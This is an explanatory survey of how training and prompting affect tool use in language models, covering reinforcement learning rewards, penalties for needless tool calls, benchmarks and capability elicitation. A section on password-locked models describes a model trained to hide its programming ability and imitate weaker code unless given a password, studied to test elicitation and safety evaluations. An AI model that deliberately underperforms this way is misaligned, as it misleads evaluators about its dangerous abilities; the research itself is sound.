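In *Meta-Reasoning Improves Tool Use in Large Language Models*, Alazraki and Rei (2025) tested whether training on one set of problems helps with others. They kept the weights of Llama 3 8B fixed and trained four new tokens, one each for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. When the model chooses one of these tokens, it fills in the numbers and Python computes the result. Llama 3 already solved 79.6% of ordinary GSM8K problems without tools, so Alazraki and Rei used versions with larger numbers.

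The table gives accuracy in per cent. ToolkenGPT is an earlier method that uses the most likely token. TECTON, the paper's method, collects several possible operations and has the original model choose one with the help of relevant examples.

| Problems with larger numbers | Chain of thought | ToolkenGPT | TECTON |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (used in training) | 37.3 | 48.4 | 45.8 |
| ASDiv | 40.6 | 45.3 | 55.3 |
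| MAWPS | 58.7 | 68.3 | 77.4 |
| SVAMP | 51.9 | 60.4 | 66.7 |

Both methods beat few-shot chain of thought on the same model, including on the three sets not used in training, so the models had learned more than the style of GSM8K. But all four sets contain school word problems, and the larger numbers make a calculator especially useful. Neither method was compared with a few-shot calculator prompt, so part of the gain might have been possible without training.

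Even after the training, removing the examples from TECTON's prompt still lowered its accuracy by about five points on average on the three new sets. The method covers only the operations it was trained on, so a square-root function would need a new token and further training.

### Copying calls that nobody needed

A teacher model that searches for facts it could already state correctly will produce traces full of needless searches. A model fine-tuned on them will learn to search too often, even if every answer is correct. Toolformer's filter removes some of these calls, because a result the model could already predict does little to lower the loss. Checking only the final answer, as in *ReAct*, doesn't remove them.

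Sun and colleagues tried to teach models to call tools only when needed by matching the training examples to what each model could already do. If a model answered a question correctly without tools, they trained it on that direct answer. If it failed, they trained it on a full trace with the tool call, the output and the final answer.

Supervised training raised accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points on all three models, but it did not consistently reduce the number of tool calls. That number rose slightly for Qwen3-4B and also for Llama-3.1-8B. The training gave the models examples of good decisions about when to call a tool, but it never penalised them for extra calls they made themselves.

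## What does reinforcement learning add, and what new errors does it bring?

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate recorded tool calls. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own calls during training, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Some models that did worse with a tool when only prompted to use it have gained a great deal from the same tool after reinforcement learning. They have also tended to call it more often than they need to.

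### One training step

Suppose the training question is again where the architect of the Sydney Opera House was born.

1. The model answers the question five times with a working search engine. Software picks the tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ. In one, the model searches for the architect and then for his birthplace. In the other four, it searches once or not at all and answers Finland.
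2. A program compares each final answer with the correct one. The attempt that ends in Denmark earns a reward of 1, and the others earn 0.
3. The program works out how much better or worse each attempt did than the group as a whole.
4. Training adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the better attempts more probable and those in the worse attempts less probable.

The quantity in step 3 is the advantage. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method, an attempt with reward *r*ᵢ has the advantage

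*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4. The correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.2)/0.4 = 2, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.2)/0.4 = −0.5. The advantage applies to every token the model wrote in an attempt, including its search queries. If all five attempts are right or all five are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

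Reinforcement learning can teach a model when to call a tool because a group of attempts at the same question shows what happens with and without the call. A recorded trace shows only one course of action, and often another model chose it. Reinforcement learning also needs only questions with known answers. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) notes that good demonstrations are much harder to collect in large numbers.

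However, if the model answers a question correctly both with and without searching, both attempts earn a reward of 1, so nothing discourages the unnecessary search.

### Learning to search

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 to search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The training questions came from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and the reward was 1 for an exact match with the correct answer. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on seven sets of questions, five of which were not used in training.

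| Method | 7 billion weights | 3 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 18.1 | 13.4 |
| Prompted search, IRCoT | 23.9 | 18.1 |
| Prompted search, Search-o1 | 20.6 | 25.5 |
| One search with the question itself | 30.4 | 27.0 |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 27.6 | 22.9 |
| Reinforcement learning with search | 43.1 | 30.3 |

(IRCoT is the 2022 method that searches with each sentence of reasoning.)

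Both prompted methods did worse than a single search that required no decision from the model. Reinforcement learning with search did much better than all three, but some of that gain came from practice with the questions. The fairest comparison is between the last two rows, where search added 15.5 points for the larger model and 7.4 for the smaller one. Those models had no instruction training, and with instruction-trained versions the gains were 11.4 and 10.1 points.

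The smaller model's gains were uneven. On Bamboogle, a set of two-part questions, the version without instruction training scored 22.4% after reinforcement learning without search, but 8.8% after reinforcement learning with search.

Jin and colleagues mainly used PPO, an older method that estimates the expected reward with a second network instead of a group average. Models learned faster with GRPO, but their rewards collapsed after many steps. The researchers also masked the search results so that the model trained only on its own text. When they trained the larger model on the retrieved text too, its average fell from 43.1% to 34.3%.

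### Learning to use Python

*SimpleTIR* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) shows the sharpest contrast between prompting and training. The experiment started from Qwen2.5-7B before any instruction training. The table shows accuracy in per cent on AIME 2024 and on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Training | Python | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 3.2 | 51.9 |
| None | Yes | 1.7 | 18.0 |
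| Reinforcement learning, SimpleRL-Zoo | No | 15.6 | 78.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, plain version | Yes | 20.8 | 73.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, SimpleTIR | Yes | 50.5 | 88.4 |

Prompting the untrained model to use Python lowered its MATH500 score by almost 34 points. After SimpleTIR's training, the model with Python scored 10 points higher on MATH500 than the text-only model. A model without instruction training is a weak test of prompting, though, because it may not follow the instructions.

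Reinforcement learning alone was not enough. The plain version scored lower than text-only training on MATH500 and no higher than a second text-only run, which reached 22.1% on AIME. SimpleTIR's gain over text-only reinforcement learning was smaller in a larger model. With 32 billion weights, it scored 59.9% on AIME 2024, compared with 50.0% for text-only training.

Reinforcement learning can start from a model fine-tuned on supervised traces. *ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) took written solutions to mathematics problems, used software to replace hand calculations with Python code and its output, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the results. It then trained the model using PPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one, and no separate reward for writing code that ran.

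| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | Not reported |
| Text traces, then reinforcement learning without Python | 40.0 | 36.7 |
| Python traces only | 40.9 | 34.5 |
| Python traces, then reinforcement learning with Python | 67.0 | 49.3 |

After the model had learned from traces, reinforcement learning raised its score by 26 points on the 2024 AIME questions and by about 15 on the 2025 questions. Training with Python took 400 steps, compared with 1,080 for the text-only version. Each AIME set has only 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 points. But Zeng and colleagues later trained the same model with a similar method and got 56.9% and 54.7%, which is good evidence that the gain is real.

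During training, the model came to use code in about 98% of its answers. Its programs grew almost five times longer, but its answers became 40% shorter overall. In one case, the model called an undefined function, `greedy`, received an error from the interpreter, and rewrote the program to include the definition. Feng and colleagues report that the traces had not explicitly taught this kind of repair.

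### How a late mistake can spoil the training

Plain reinforcement learning did badly in the SimpleTIR experiment because training became unstable when the model could call Python several times. Xue and colleagues trace the problem to the interpreter's output, which can differ from the text the model learned from. After reading this output, the model more often writes improbable tokens. These become part of the model's input before the next call, and its text can degenerate into nonsense.

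Improbable tokens then cause trouble in the weight update. Both GRPO and PPO scale the update for each token by a ratio:

*ρ* = (probability of the token now) / (probability when the model wrote it)

If a token's old probability was 0.5, the ratio of its new probability to its old one can't exceed 2. But if other updates raise a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.002, the ratio is 20. The usual algorithm limits the effect of large ratios in attempts with positive advantages, but not in those with negative ones. A few unlikely tokens in a failed attempt can therefore produce a very large update.

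Reinforcement learning can also penalise the wrong steps. A model may make two sensible tool calls and then write nonsense. Because the whole attempt earns one low reward, training makes the sensible calls less likely too. Xue and colleagues found that this pushes the model towards using the tool only once.

Their remedy is to leave an attempt out of training if any turn in it contains neither a complete program nor a final answer. This raised the AIME 2024 score from 20.8% to 50.5%. Stopping such attempts early but still training on them reached only 26.1%, which suggests that the misplaced blame caused much of the harm. *PruneTIR* (2026) instead removes bad tool calls while a trained model is answering.

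### Scoring the call itself

A reward for the final answer says nothing about which part of a call was wrong. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, used training data in which the correct calls were known, so they could give partial credit. A response earns 1 point for the right format, plus

6 × (points earned / points available) − 3

for its calls. Suppose the correct call has three arguments. There is one point for the tool's name, one for the argument names and one for each value, which makes five. A model that gets everything right except a date earns four of them, and its total reward is 1 + 6 × 0.8 − 3 = 2.8, out of a possible 4. An attempt with the right date earns more, so training can favour it even when no attempt is far off.

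Qian and colleagues trained on 4,000 examples and compared the result with supervised fine-tuning on the same number. These are overall scores on the Berkeley benchmark, in per cent:

| Model | Untrained | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19.4 | 40.7 | 46.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.0 | 42.0 | 53.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.0 | 36.5 | 58.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.1 | 44.2 | 44.1 |

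Reinforcement learning clearly outperformed supervised fine-tuning for the Qwen models but made no difference for Llama. The benefit carried over to a search task, though it was small for the largest model. On Bamboogle with web search, Qwen2.5-7B scored 69.6% without further training, 72.0% after reinforcement learning and 30.4% after supervised fine-tuning. Much of reinforcement learning's advantage there came from avoiding the drop that supervised fine-tuning caused.

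Some versions of the training made models worse at declining irrelevant tools. The 7-billion-parameter model correctly declined them in 62.7% of cases before training. This fell to 14.2% after a little supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO, but rose to 76.7% with GRPO alone. The smallest model fell from 82.5% to 56.4% even with GRPO alone, but its original score was misleading. It had scored well partly because it seldom called any tool, doing so in fewer than half of the cases where one was relevant.

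Rewarding longer reasoning before a tool call also made the smallest model worse. Its overall score fell from 46.2% to 33.2%, and it declined irrelevant tools only 4.5% of the time. When Qi varied reasoning length without any training, small Qwen models also did worse with longer reasoning.

Rewarding tool use directly doesn't reliably help. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), rewarding a model only for correct answers raised its score on a document-reading test from 50.2% to 62.6%. Adding a conditional reward for tool use gave mixed results across the benchmarks. Training in stages, with direct supervision of the tool calls, worked best on nearly all of them.

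### What a tool puts within reach

On one view, reinforcement learning mostly makes a model's existing good answers more frequent, because a solution the model would never write can't earn a reward. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, argue that tools loosen this limit and offer two proofs.

The first concerns a problem whose solution includes the output of a random function, a string of *m* binary digits that nobody can predict from the input. A model with a tool can look up the output. The same model without the tool has to guess, so

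*P*(solution without the tool) = *P*(solution with the tool) × 2⁻ᵐ

With 20 digits, the second factor is about one in a million. If the model finds the solution half the time with the tool, it will find it about once in two million attempts without it. For a suitable probability threshold, the solution is therefore within reach only with the tool.

The second proof is closer to ordinary problems. A program that checks every number up to ten million takes a few dozen tokens. Writing out the checks in words, at ten tokens each, would take 100 million tokens. For any fixed limit on length, some problems are large enough that only the program fits.

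These theorems concern what is possible and don't address most of what went wrong in the 2023 tests. They show that suitable problems exist, but not that GSM8K or HotpotQA contains many of them. The first proof also assumes that the model writes the right call with reasonable probability. The theorems don't guarantee that training will find the solution. If the right call turns up once in a million attempts, all eight attempts in a group will almost always fail, and every advantage will be zero.

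Lin and Xu's argument also has a weaker step, which assumes that a model with a tool keeps all its text-only solutions because it can ignore the tool. Being able to ignore the tool keeps those solutions possible, but the first theorem requires their probability to stay above the threshold. Paturi and colleagues found models that answered far worse when a tool was available, even when they didn't call it.

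Lin and Xu also tested Qwen3-8B with and without Python on 512 hard mathematics problems, allowing up to 256 attempts at each. The model with Python solved 82.0% of the problems at least once, and the model without it solved 68.4%. Of all 512 problems, 15.4% were solved only with Python and 1.8% only without it. The model with Python led by about nine percentage points even on the problems that depended least on computation.

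Some of the gain may come from reinforcement learning rather than Python, because in this comparison only the model with Python had been through it. Lin and Xu point to earlier evidence that text-only reinforcement learning often lowers the number of problems a model can solve given many attempts, so the text-only model without it may not be an easy baseline to beat.

### More calls than the answers need

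If the reward counts only correct answers, calling a tool doesn't reduce it. Zeng and colleagues point out that even a tiny improvement in accuracy then favours calling. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B this way, its rounds of tool calls per problem rose from 2.2 to 6.8. Their introduction gives a 65% rise during training, but that figure seems to come from a different comparison. On simple GSM8K questions, four models trained with reinforcement learning averaged 1.42 calls, compared with 0.86 for six ordinary open models.

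The extra calls did not always help. On simple and complex GSM8K questions combined, three of those four trained models scored about 4 to 8 points lower with Python than without it. The fourth, SimpleTIR, scored 10 points higher with Python.

To discourage needless calls, Zeng and colleagues continued the training with a small penalty for calls. A correct answer still received a reward of 1, but lost 0.05 for each call, up to 16 calls. A wrong answer received −1 regardless of the number of calls. They also increased the group to 32 attempts, to make it more likely that one would solve the problem with few calls. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the average number of rounds of calls in brackets.

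| Model and reward | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, correctness only | 92.3 (2.2) | 40.0 (4.5) | 23.3 (8.6) |
| 7B, with a charge for calls | 92.4 (0.3) | 35.8 (2.3) | 24.2 (2.5) |
| 32B, correctness only | 94.1 (0.5) | 56.9 (3.2) | 54.7 (4.1) |
| 32B, with a charge for calls | 94.9 (0.1) | 59.2 (1.5) | 53.3 (1.7) |

Zeng and colleagues report that tool calls fell by 66.7% for the smaller model and 60.7% for the larger one, while average accuracy barely changed. On GSM8K, the smaller model stopped making almost all its calls with no loss of accuracy, so those calls had been unnecessary.

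They also tried preference training, which shows a model pairs of its answers and makes the better one more probable. To make the pairs, they ran the model 1,024 times on each GSM8K training question. The preferred answer in each pair was correct and used at most one tool call, while the other answered the same question with many calls. Calls fell by 82.8% for ReTool-32B, which had been making about three per question, but by only 22.7% for Qwen3-8B. Accuracy with tools rose by 3% for ReTool-32B and 1% for Qwen3-8B.

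### The price of discouraging calls

A charge for calls can put a model off a tool that would have helped. Suppose the model is right with probability *p*₀ without a call and *p*₁ with one. Under Zeng and colleagues' reward, the call pays only if

1.95 × *p*₁ > 2 × *p*₀

If the model is right 80% of the time on its own, the call only has to raise this to just over 82%. With a charge of 0.5, the left side would be 1.5 × *p*₁, and a model that is right 60% of the time on its own would have no reason to use a tool that raised this to 79%.

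The reward design avoids discouraging calls that the model needs. The penalty for calls applies only to correct answers, so a failed search doesn't reduce the reward further, and a correct answer with 16 calls still earns 0.2, far more than a wrong one. If the penalty also applied to wrong answers, a model that was still bad at searching might stop searching before it had learned to do it well.

The results on hard problems give some reason for caution. The penalty lowered the smaller model's score on AIME 2024 by about four points. Preference training lowered Qwen3-8B's score on the same set from 43.3% to 33.3%, although its score on AIME 2025 rose by almost seven points. Each set has only 30 questions, so either change could be chance. But the preference pairs came only from school problems, which a model can usually solve without Python, and learning to use Python less on those may not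 suit competition problems.

Another risk is that group-based training can magnify a small penalty on tool calls. Suppose four attempts are all correct and make zero, one, two and three calls. If each call lowers the reward by 0.05, the rewards are 1, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85. Their mean is 0.925 and their standard deviation is about 0.056. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training then pushes the model away from two correct answers as strongly as if they had been wrong.

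Lin and Xu had this problem when they added a bonus for using code early, and their training became unstable. They solved it by adding a limited adjustment to the advantage after the division, so that correct answers keep a positive advantage. Zeng and colleagues put their penalty in the reward itself and report stable training, so the problem doesn't always arise.

Lin and Xu's adjusted bonus also shows that training can change how a model uses code without improving its answers. With the bonus, their model wrote its first program after about 1,000 tokens instead of 4,000 and used 3.3 rounds of code per problem instead of 1.3, but its accuracy on AIME 2025 stayed the same.

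All of Zeng and colleagues' experiments used Python and mathematics, where a model can often work out the answer in text. A fair test of their penalty for tool use would include questions that reasoning alone cannot answer, such as what the weather is this morning. *MATCH* (2026) describes similar penalties in other recent methods.

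## How far can tool use be drawn out of a model by prompting alone?

Most leading models of late 2026 have had so much training in tool use that they can usually call a new tool from a description alone. Prompting appears to achieve more than it did in 2023 because the prompt no longer has to teach the model how to use tools, only describe the new one.

### New tools from a description

*MCP-Atlas* (2026) comes close to this everyday situation. Its 1,000 tasks involve 220 tools on 36 real servers that use the Model Context Protocol, and the requests don't name any tool. Scale, the company behind the benchmark, shows each model descriptions of 10 to 25 tools, including some that seem plausible but aren't needed, and adds no instructions of its own. A typical task takes three to six calls. Another language model marks the final answer against a list of facts, and an answer needs 75% of the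 marks to pass.

| Model | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 88.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.2% |

The margins of error are two or three points, so the top three are roughly level. The gap between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol is much too large to be due to chance.

In one task, a model must find the abstract of a 2024 paper on advertising, and then the start date and locality of the user's most engaging advertising campaign. GPT-5 and GLM 4.5 both found the abstract. GPT-5 then searched the right database and found that three campaigns tied for first place, while GLM 4.5 looked for the campaigns in a database about construction companies and gave up.

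The most common problem in Scale's breakdown of failures was making no tool call (36%), while wrong arguments accounted for 14%. The breakdown seems to date from when the best model passed only 62.3% of tasks.

These tools may not be very new to the models, though. The servers include GitHub, Slack and Google Maps, which have years of public documentation. The benchmark is a better test of choosing and combining tools than of learning unfamiliar ones.

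The tools in τ-bench belong to imaginary businesses. The model plays a customer-service agent who talks to a simulated customer and has to follow the company's policy while looking up and changing records. According to *CAST* (2026), the airline version has 13 tools and 50 tasks, and the shop version has 15 tools and 115 tasks. A later telecom version gives the customer tools too, so the model must talk the customer through using them. Small differences in score mean little, because *J-tau* (2026) reports that some tasks are still impossible or have no single correct outcome, and that the way the benchmark combines scores overestimates some models.

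Models do far worse when they have to build the customer-service agent themselves. *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) gave them a business's records, a client with requirements, a working API and some existing code, then tested the resulting agents with simulated customers. The agents that Claude Opus 5 built passed 23.9% of these trials, while agents written by experts passed 82.2%. The same model passes 85.8% of the *MCP-Atlas* tasks. The two tests differ in many ways, one of which is that in *MCP-Atlas* somebody has already worked out and written down what each tool is for.

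### How much is the prompt and how much is the training?

A clean test would compare a base model, which has only learned to predict text, with a version of it trained on tool use, giving both the same prompt about the same invented tools. Hsieh and colleagues (2023) used renamed cloud commands, which are close to invented tools, but their experiment did not include such a pair of models.

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (Alice AI Team, 2026) offers the nearest recent evidence. The team, from the Russian company Yandex, compared its own base model with several others. It first fine-tuned every model on the same recordings of tool use, rather than trying to draw tool use out by prompting. It also wrote tests of single steps for models that could not yet finish a whole task.

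The team's last stage of pretraining used 280 billion tokens of worked reasoning and recorded tool use. To see what this stage added, the team applied the same fine-tuning to copies of the model from before and after it. The scores are percentages for a single attempt at each task.

| Test | Before the stage | After the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Berkeley benchmark (function calls) | 67.8 | 69.2 |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 69.1 | 73.8 |
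| VitaBench (everyday services) | 15.7 | 23.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 31.0 | 54.2 |

The extra stage hardly changed the score for function calls but made a big difference to software repair. Modest fine-tuning may be enough for a strong base model to make good individual calls, while long tasks seem to need more training.

Better reasoning alone doesn't explain these gains, because a model can be good at hard mathematics and still need to learn how to use tools. In an earlier experiment, the team ran the reasoning stage without recordings of tool use. After the usual fine-tuning, that model did substantially worse than a Qwen base model on most of the agent tests. Adding the recordings closed much of the gap.

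This also means a base model may now have had some tool training. If someone repeated the 2023 tests on a 2026 base model and the tools helped, recordings of tool use in its pretraining data could be the reason.

### One skill, several formats

Even a model trained to use tools may do better outside the format its developers built for tool calls. *Small Reasoning Models are Instruction Followers in Function Calling* (Taheri, Naaman and colleagues, 2026) compares two setups for small models. The first uses the built-in format, with its special markers. The second describes the tools in ordinary instructions, lets the model reason, and treats the call as a normal reply. The table shows average accuracy (%) on the Berkeley benchmark's older questions and on its "live" questions, which come from real users.

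| Model | Older: built-in | Older: instructions | Live: built-in | Live: instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 Mini | 9.5 | 77.4 | 30.0 | 44.3 |
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 71.8 | 76.5 | 53.0 | 57.7 |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 83.0 | 84.0 | 74.6 | 72.8 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 88.6 | 94.1 | 81.5 | 86.7 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 88.8 | 94.9 | 75.5 | 83.3 |

Instructions did better in nine of the ten comparisons. Anyone who tested Phi-4 Mini only in the built-in format on the older questions would have concluded that it could barely call a function.

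I would not read much into the smaller gaps.

For Qwen-3 4B on the older questions, almost all of the lead of instructions over the built-in format comes from the simplest category, where the model has only one function available. It scored 96.0% there with instructions and 75.3% in the built-in format. But it scored 96.5% in the built-in format when it had to choose among several functions, which should be harder. Claude 4.5 Sonnet shows the same pattern in its built-in format (72.6% with one function and 95.5% with several), so a difference in scoring may explain part of the lead.

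### Demonstrations that help, and some that get in the way

Base models can depend heavily on demonstrations. In every setting the Alice AI Team tried without demonstrations, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base scored close to zero on hard reasoning tests. With one worked example in the prompt, it solved 38.1% of the programming problems in LiveCodeBench, one of those tests.

The team's own model shows that the effect can change direction. These are the percentages of LiveCodeBench problems that it solved at least once in five attempts:

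| Version | No demonstration | One demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reasoning stage | 37.1 | 63.1 |
| After the reasoning stage | 80.9 | 69.0 |

One demonstration raised the score by 26 points before the stage and lowered it by 12 points after it. The team suggests that on hard problems, a demonstration can limit how long a model reasons. The measured gain from the stage also depended on whether the prompt included a demonstration, at 6 points with one and 44 without.

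Demonstrations can also change which question a model answers. During development, the team asked a version of the model how old various writers were when they died. It correctly answered 26 for Lermontov, but after a demonstration stating that Pushkin was born in 1799, it answered 1814, the year of Lermontov's birth. More varied training data removed the problem in the cases the team tested.

In other cases, a demonstration gets a model to use something it has already worked out. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, placed 16 fruits on a hidden four-by-four grid. The model saw only a list of fruits, which traced a random walk between neighbouring squares. It had to infer the rule "move two squares to the right" from a few pairs, such as "lime" and "fig", and apply it to another fruit. Three Qwen3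 base models did better when the prompt also contained solved cases from other grids, with the fruits in different places.

The researchers trained a probe to read from the model's activations which fruits were neighbours on the grid. The probe worked about equally well with no demonstrations and with 32, so the model was building a map of the grid either way. But erasing the map harmed the answers more when the prompt contained demonstrations. The demonstrations seem to have made the model rely more on a map it already had. The grid task involves no tools, but similar demonstrations also helped on web tasks, which are closer to tool use.

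### What a low score can prove

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it, which people often confuse. A model exhibits a capability if it performs well with the prompt it is given, and possesses it if it would perform well with some reasonable prompt. A prompt is reasonable if it doesn't effectively provide the capability itself. For translating French words, asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but including a French–English dictionary in the prompt is not.

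If *a*(*s*) is a model's true success rate with the set-up *s*, then

best possible success rate = max *a*(*s*) over all reasonable set-ups ≥ *a*(the set-up tested)

A low score is therefore only a lower bound on what the model can do. The set-up includes the surrounding software as well as the prompt. In April 2026, Scale replaced the 20-turn limit on *MCP-Atlas* with a limit of 100 tool calls, added retries for temporary errors and upgraded the model that marks the answers. Claude Opus 4.5 had passed 62.3% of the tasks and now passes 69.8%. The model itself had not changed, though some of the gain could come from the new marking or from a different reasoning setting.

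The bound can fail in two ways. The first is that the best prompt may owe part of its score to luck. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts, each on 100 new questions, and every prompt has a true success rate of 50%. The best of them will score about 59%. The evaluator can avoid this error by picking the prompt on one set of questions and measuring it on another.

A prompt can also contain the test answers. In December 2025, the Princeton researchers behind the *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard removed all the results for an agent that used few-shot prompting, because its demonstrations included examples from the test.

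With tools, it is harder than with a dictionary to tell a reasonable prompt from one that gives away the answer. Describing an invented tool is fair, because nobody could use it without a description. Including a worked solution to the test question is clearly unfair. Demonstrating the exact function the question needs falls somewhere in between.

### Recovering an ability that prompting misses

It is hard to study hidden abilities in ordinary models, because a failure may simply mean that the ability isn't there. Greenblatt and colleagues got round this by hiding an ability on purpose:

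1. They took a model with 7 billion weights that was good at programming, and trained it to write good code only when the prompt contained a password.
2. Without the password, the model learned to imitate the poor code of a much weaker model.
3. They then fine-tuned it on a few good solutions, without using the password.
4. Finally, they tested it on new problems, again without the password.

On programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single solution often recovered most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a full solution. On a fourth task, explaining what is wrong with code, the model improved quickly but never matched its performance with the password.

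The multiple-choice prompts included a correctly answered question, and the locked model still did badly, as it had been trained to. So a demonstration in the prompt can fail to elicit an ability that the model has and that fine-tuning can recover. Because the researchers built the lock themselves, the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary models.

The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the locked model trained on solutions from a weaker model, Llama 7B, it stayed well short of its full ability on many tasks, regardless of the number of solutions. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the ability in programming and in explaining mistakes. It worked less well in mathematics because the locked model almost never wrote a correct solution that training could reward.

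Natural failures may be harder to undo. In a test with tiny models, those locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked later. Greenblatt and colleagues also warn that their method does not measure how much a model could gain from tools.

### Revealed or newly taught?

When a model gets better at using a tool after training, the training may have brought out an existing ability or created a new one. Several clues help distinguish these cases, but none is decisive.

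The amount of data helps show whether a model learned a skill from the examples or already had it. A single solution can't teach a model to program, so if one is enough, the model could already program. The 3,000 tool traces in the ReAct experiments are harder to interpret, because that many are enough to teach something new.

The speed of learning can also suggest whether training draws out an existing ability or teaches a new one. On most of Greenblatt and colleagues' tasks, 512 examples worked little better than four, as one would expect if the ability were already there. In *TIR-Bench*, a model trained to rotate pictures before reading them kept improving up to 15,000 pictures, which looks more like teaching. But slow progress doesn't prove that an ability is new, since the multiple-choice questions took hundreds of examples even though the ability was already present.

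Transfer to other tasks also helps show whether training unlocked an existing ability or taught a new one. In the password experiments, fine-tuning on one area of mathematics unlocked the others, and training could also unlock abilities with a different password. Gorilla, by contrast, mostly learned a particular catalogue of functions, which is new knowledge.

Another approach is to let the untrained model try many times. If it succeeds now and then, training may only have made a rare success common. The Alice AI model solved 33.3% of the 2026 AIME problems at least once in 32 attempts before its reasoning stage, and 96.7% after it. That looks like a new ability, but it need not be. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 32 is

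1 − (1 − *p*)³²

This is about 33% when *p* is 1.25% and about 97% when *p* is 10%. If the problems were all equally hard, the whole jump could come from making an existing kind of success eight times as common.

It also helps to give both versions the same light fine-tuning, as the Alice AI Team did. If the later version were only better at the test's format, this should remove most of its lead. The later version still led by 6.6 points on competitive programming, and the team concludes that the reasoning stage taught more than a format.

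By these standards, writing Python to solve word problems looks largely like an ability that prompting revealed, since the models of 2022 could often do it without demonstrations. Searching over several steps looks more like something models had to learn, since training helped a great deal while prompting helped little.

### What better set-ups are worth

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compare the gains from tools, prompts and added software by estimating how much more computation the original training would have needed to produce the same improvement. If a model trained with *C* units of computation does as well with a tool as a model trained with *C′* units does without it, the compute-equivalent gain is *C′*/*C*.

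| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | More than 20 | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| WebGPT, a model fine-tuned to browse the web | More than 13 | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Few-shot prompting | More than 26 on one benchmark, less on others | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Chain of thought | More than 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
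| LATS, an agent that tries and compares many steps | More than 10 in programming | None | About 80 times |

The results in the first two rows required fine-tuning, so they don't show that prompting alone can teach a model to use a tool. The few-shot figure comes from language tests that didn't involve tools.

The figure for Toolformer is based on its outperforming GPT-3, which Davidson and colleagues estimate took 20 times as much computation to train. A chain-of-thought prompt for GPT-3 would probably have narrowed the gap. Davidson and colleagues took all their data from other people's papers, which tend to report the tests where a method does well, and they have little confidence in any single estimate. They also note that the measure doesn't work when no amount of training would let a model do the task without the tool.

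Still, adding a tool to a leading model is cheap enough to matter even if the gains are half as large. Many more people can afford to do that than to train such a model, which costs tens of millions of dollars or more.

### Testing for dangerous abilities

Developers test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or chemical weapons. If they underestimate these abilities, they could release a model they would otherwise have held back.

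Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend testing with the best available tools, prompts and added software. Because someone may find a better set-up after release, they also suggest a safety buffer. For example, if a developer would consider a model dangerous once it could do 50% of a set of tasks, and thinks later improvements might add 20 percentage points, the developer should take precautions once the model can do 30%.

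Fine-tuning is a further safeguard. According to Greenblatt and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all announced plans by 2024 to use it in their evaluations. Anthropic did so with Claude 3, training it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Greenblatt and colleagues think using an earlier model's demonstrations makes such a test less reassuring, because in their own experiments a weaker teacher often failed to bring out everything a model could do.

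Thorough elicitation can give a misleading picture of what most people will get. After fine-tuning, the Alice AI model completed 94.9% of τ²-bench tasks at least once in four attempts, but only 73.8% on a single attempt. When a customer asks to change a flight, the model gets one attempt, and a wrong booking may be hard to undo. For this reason, τ-bench uses a stricter measure called pass^*k*, which counts a task only if the model succeeds in all *k* attempts.

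Repeated attempts are more realistic when something can check the answers. A programmer can run eight versions of a program and keep the one that passes the tests, but a student with 32 different answers to a competition problem can't tell which is right.

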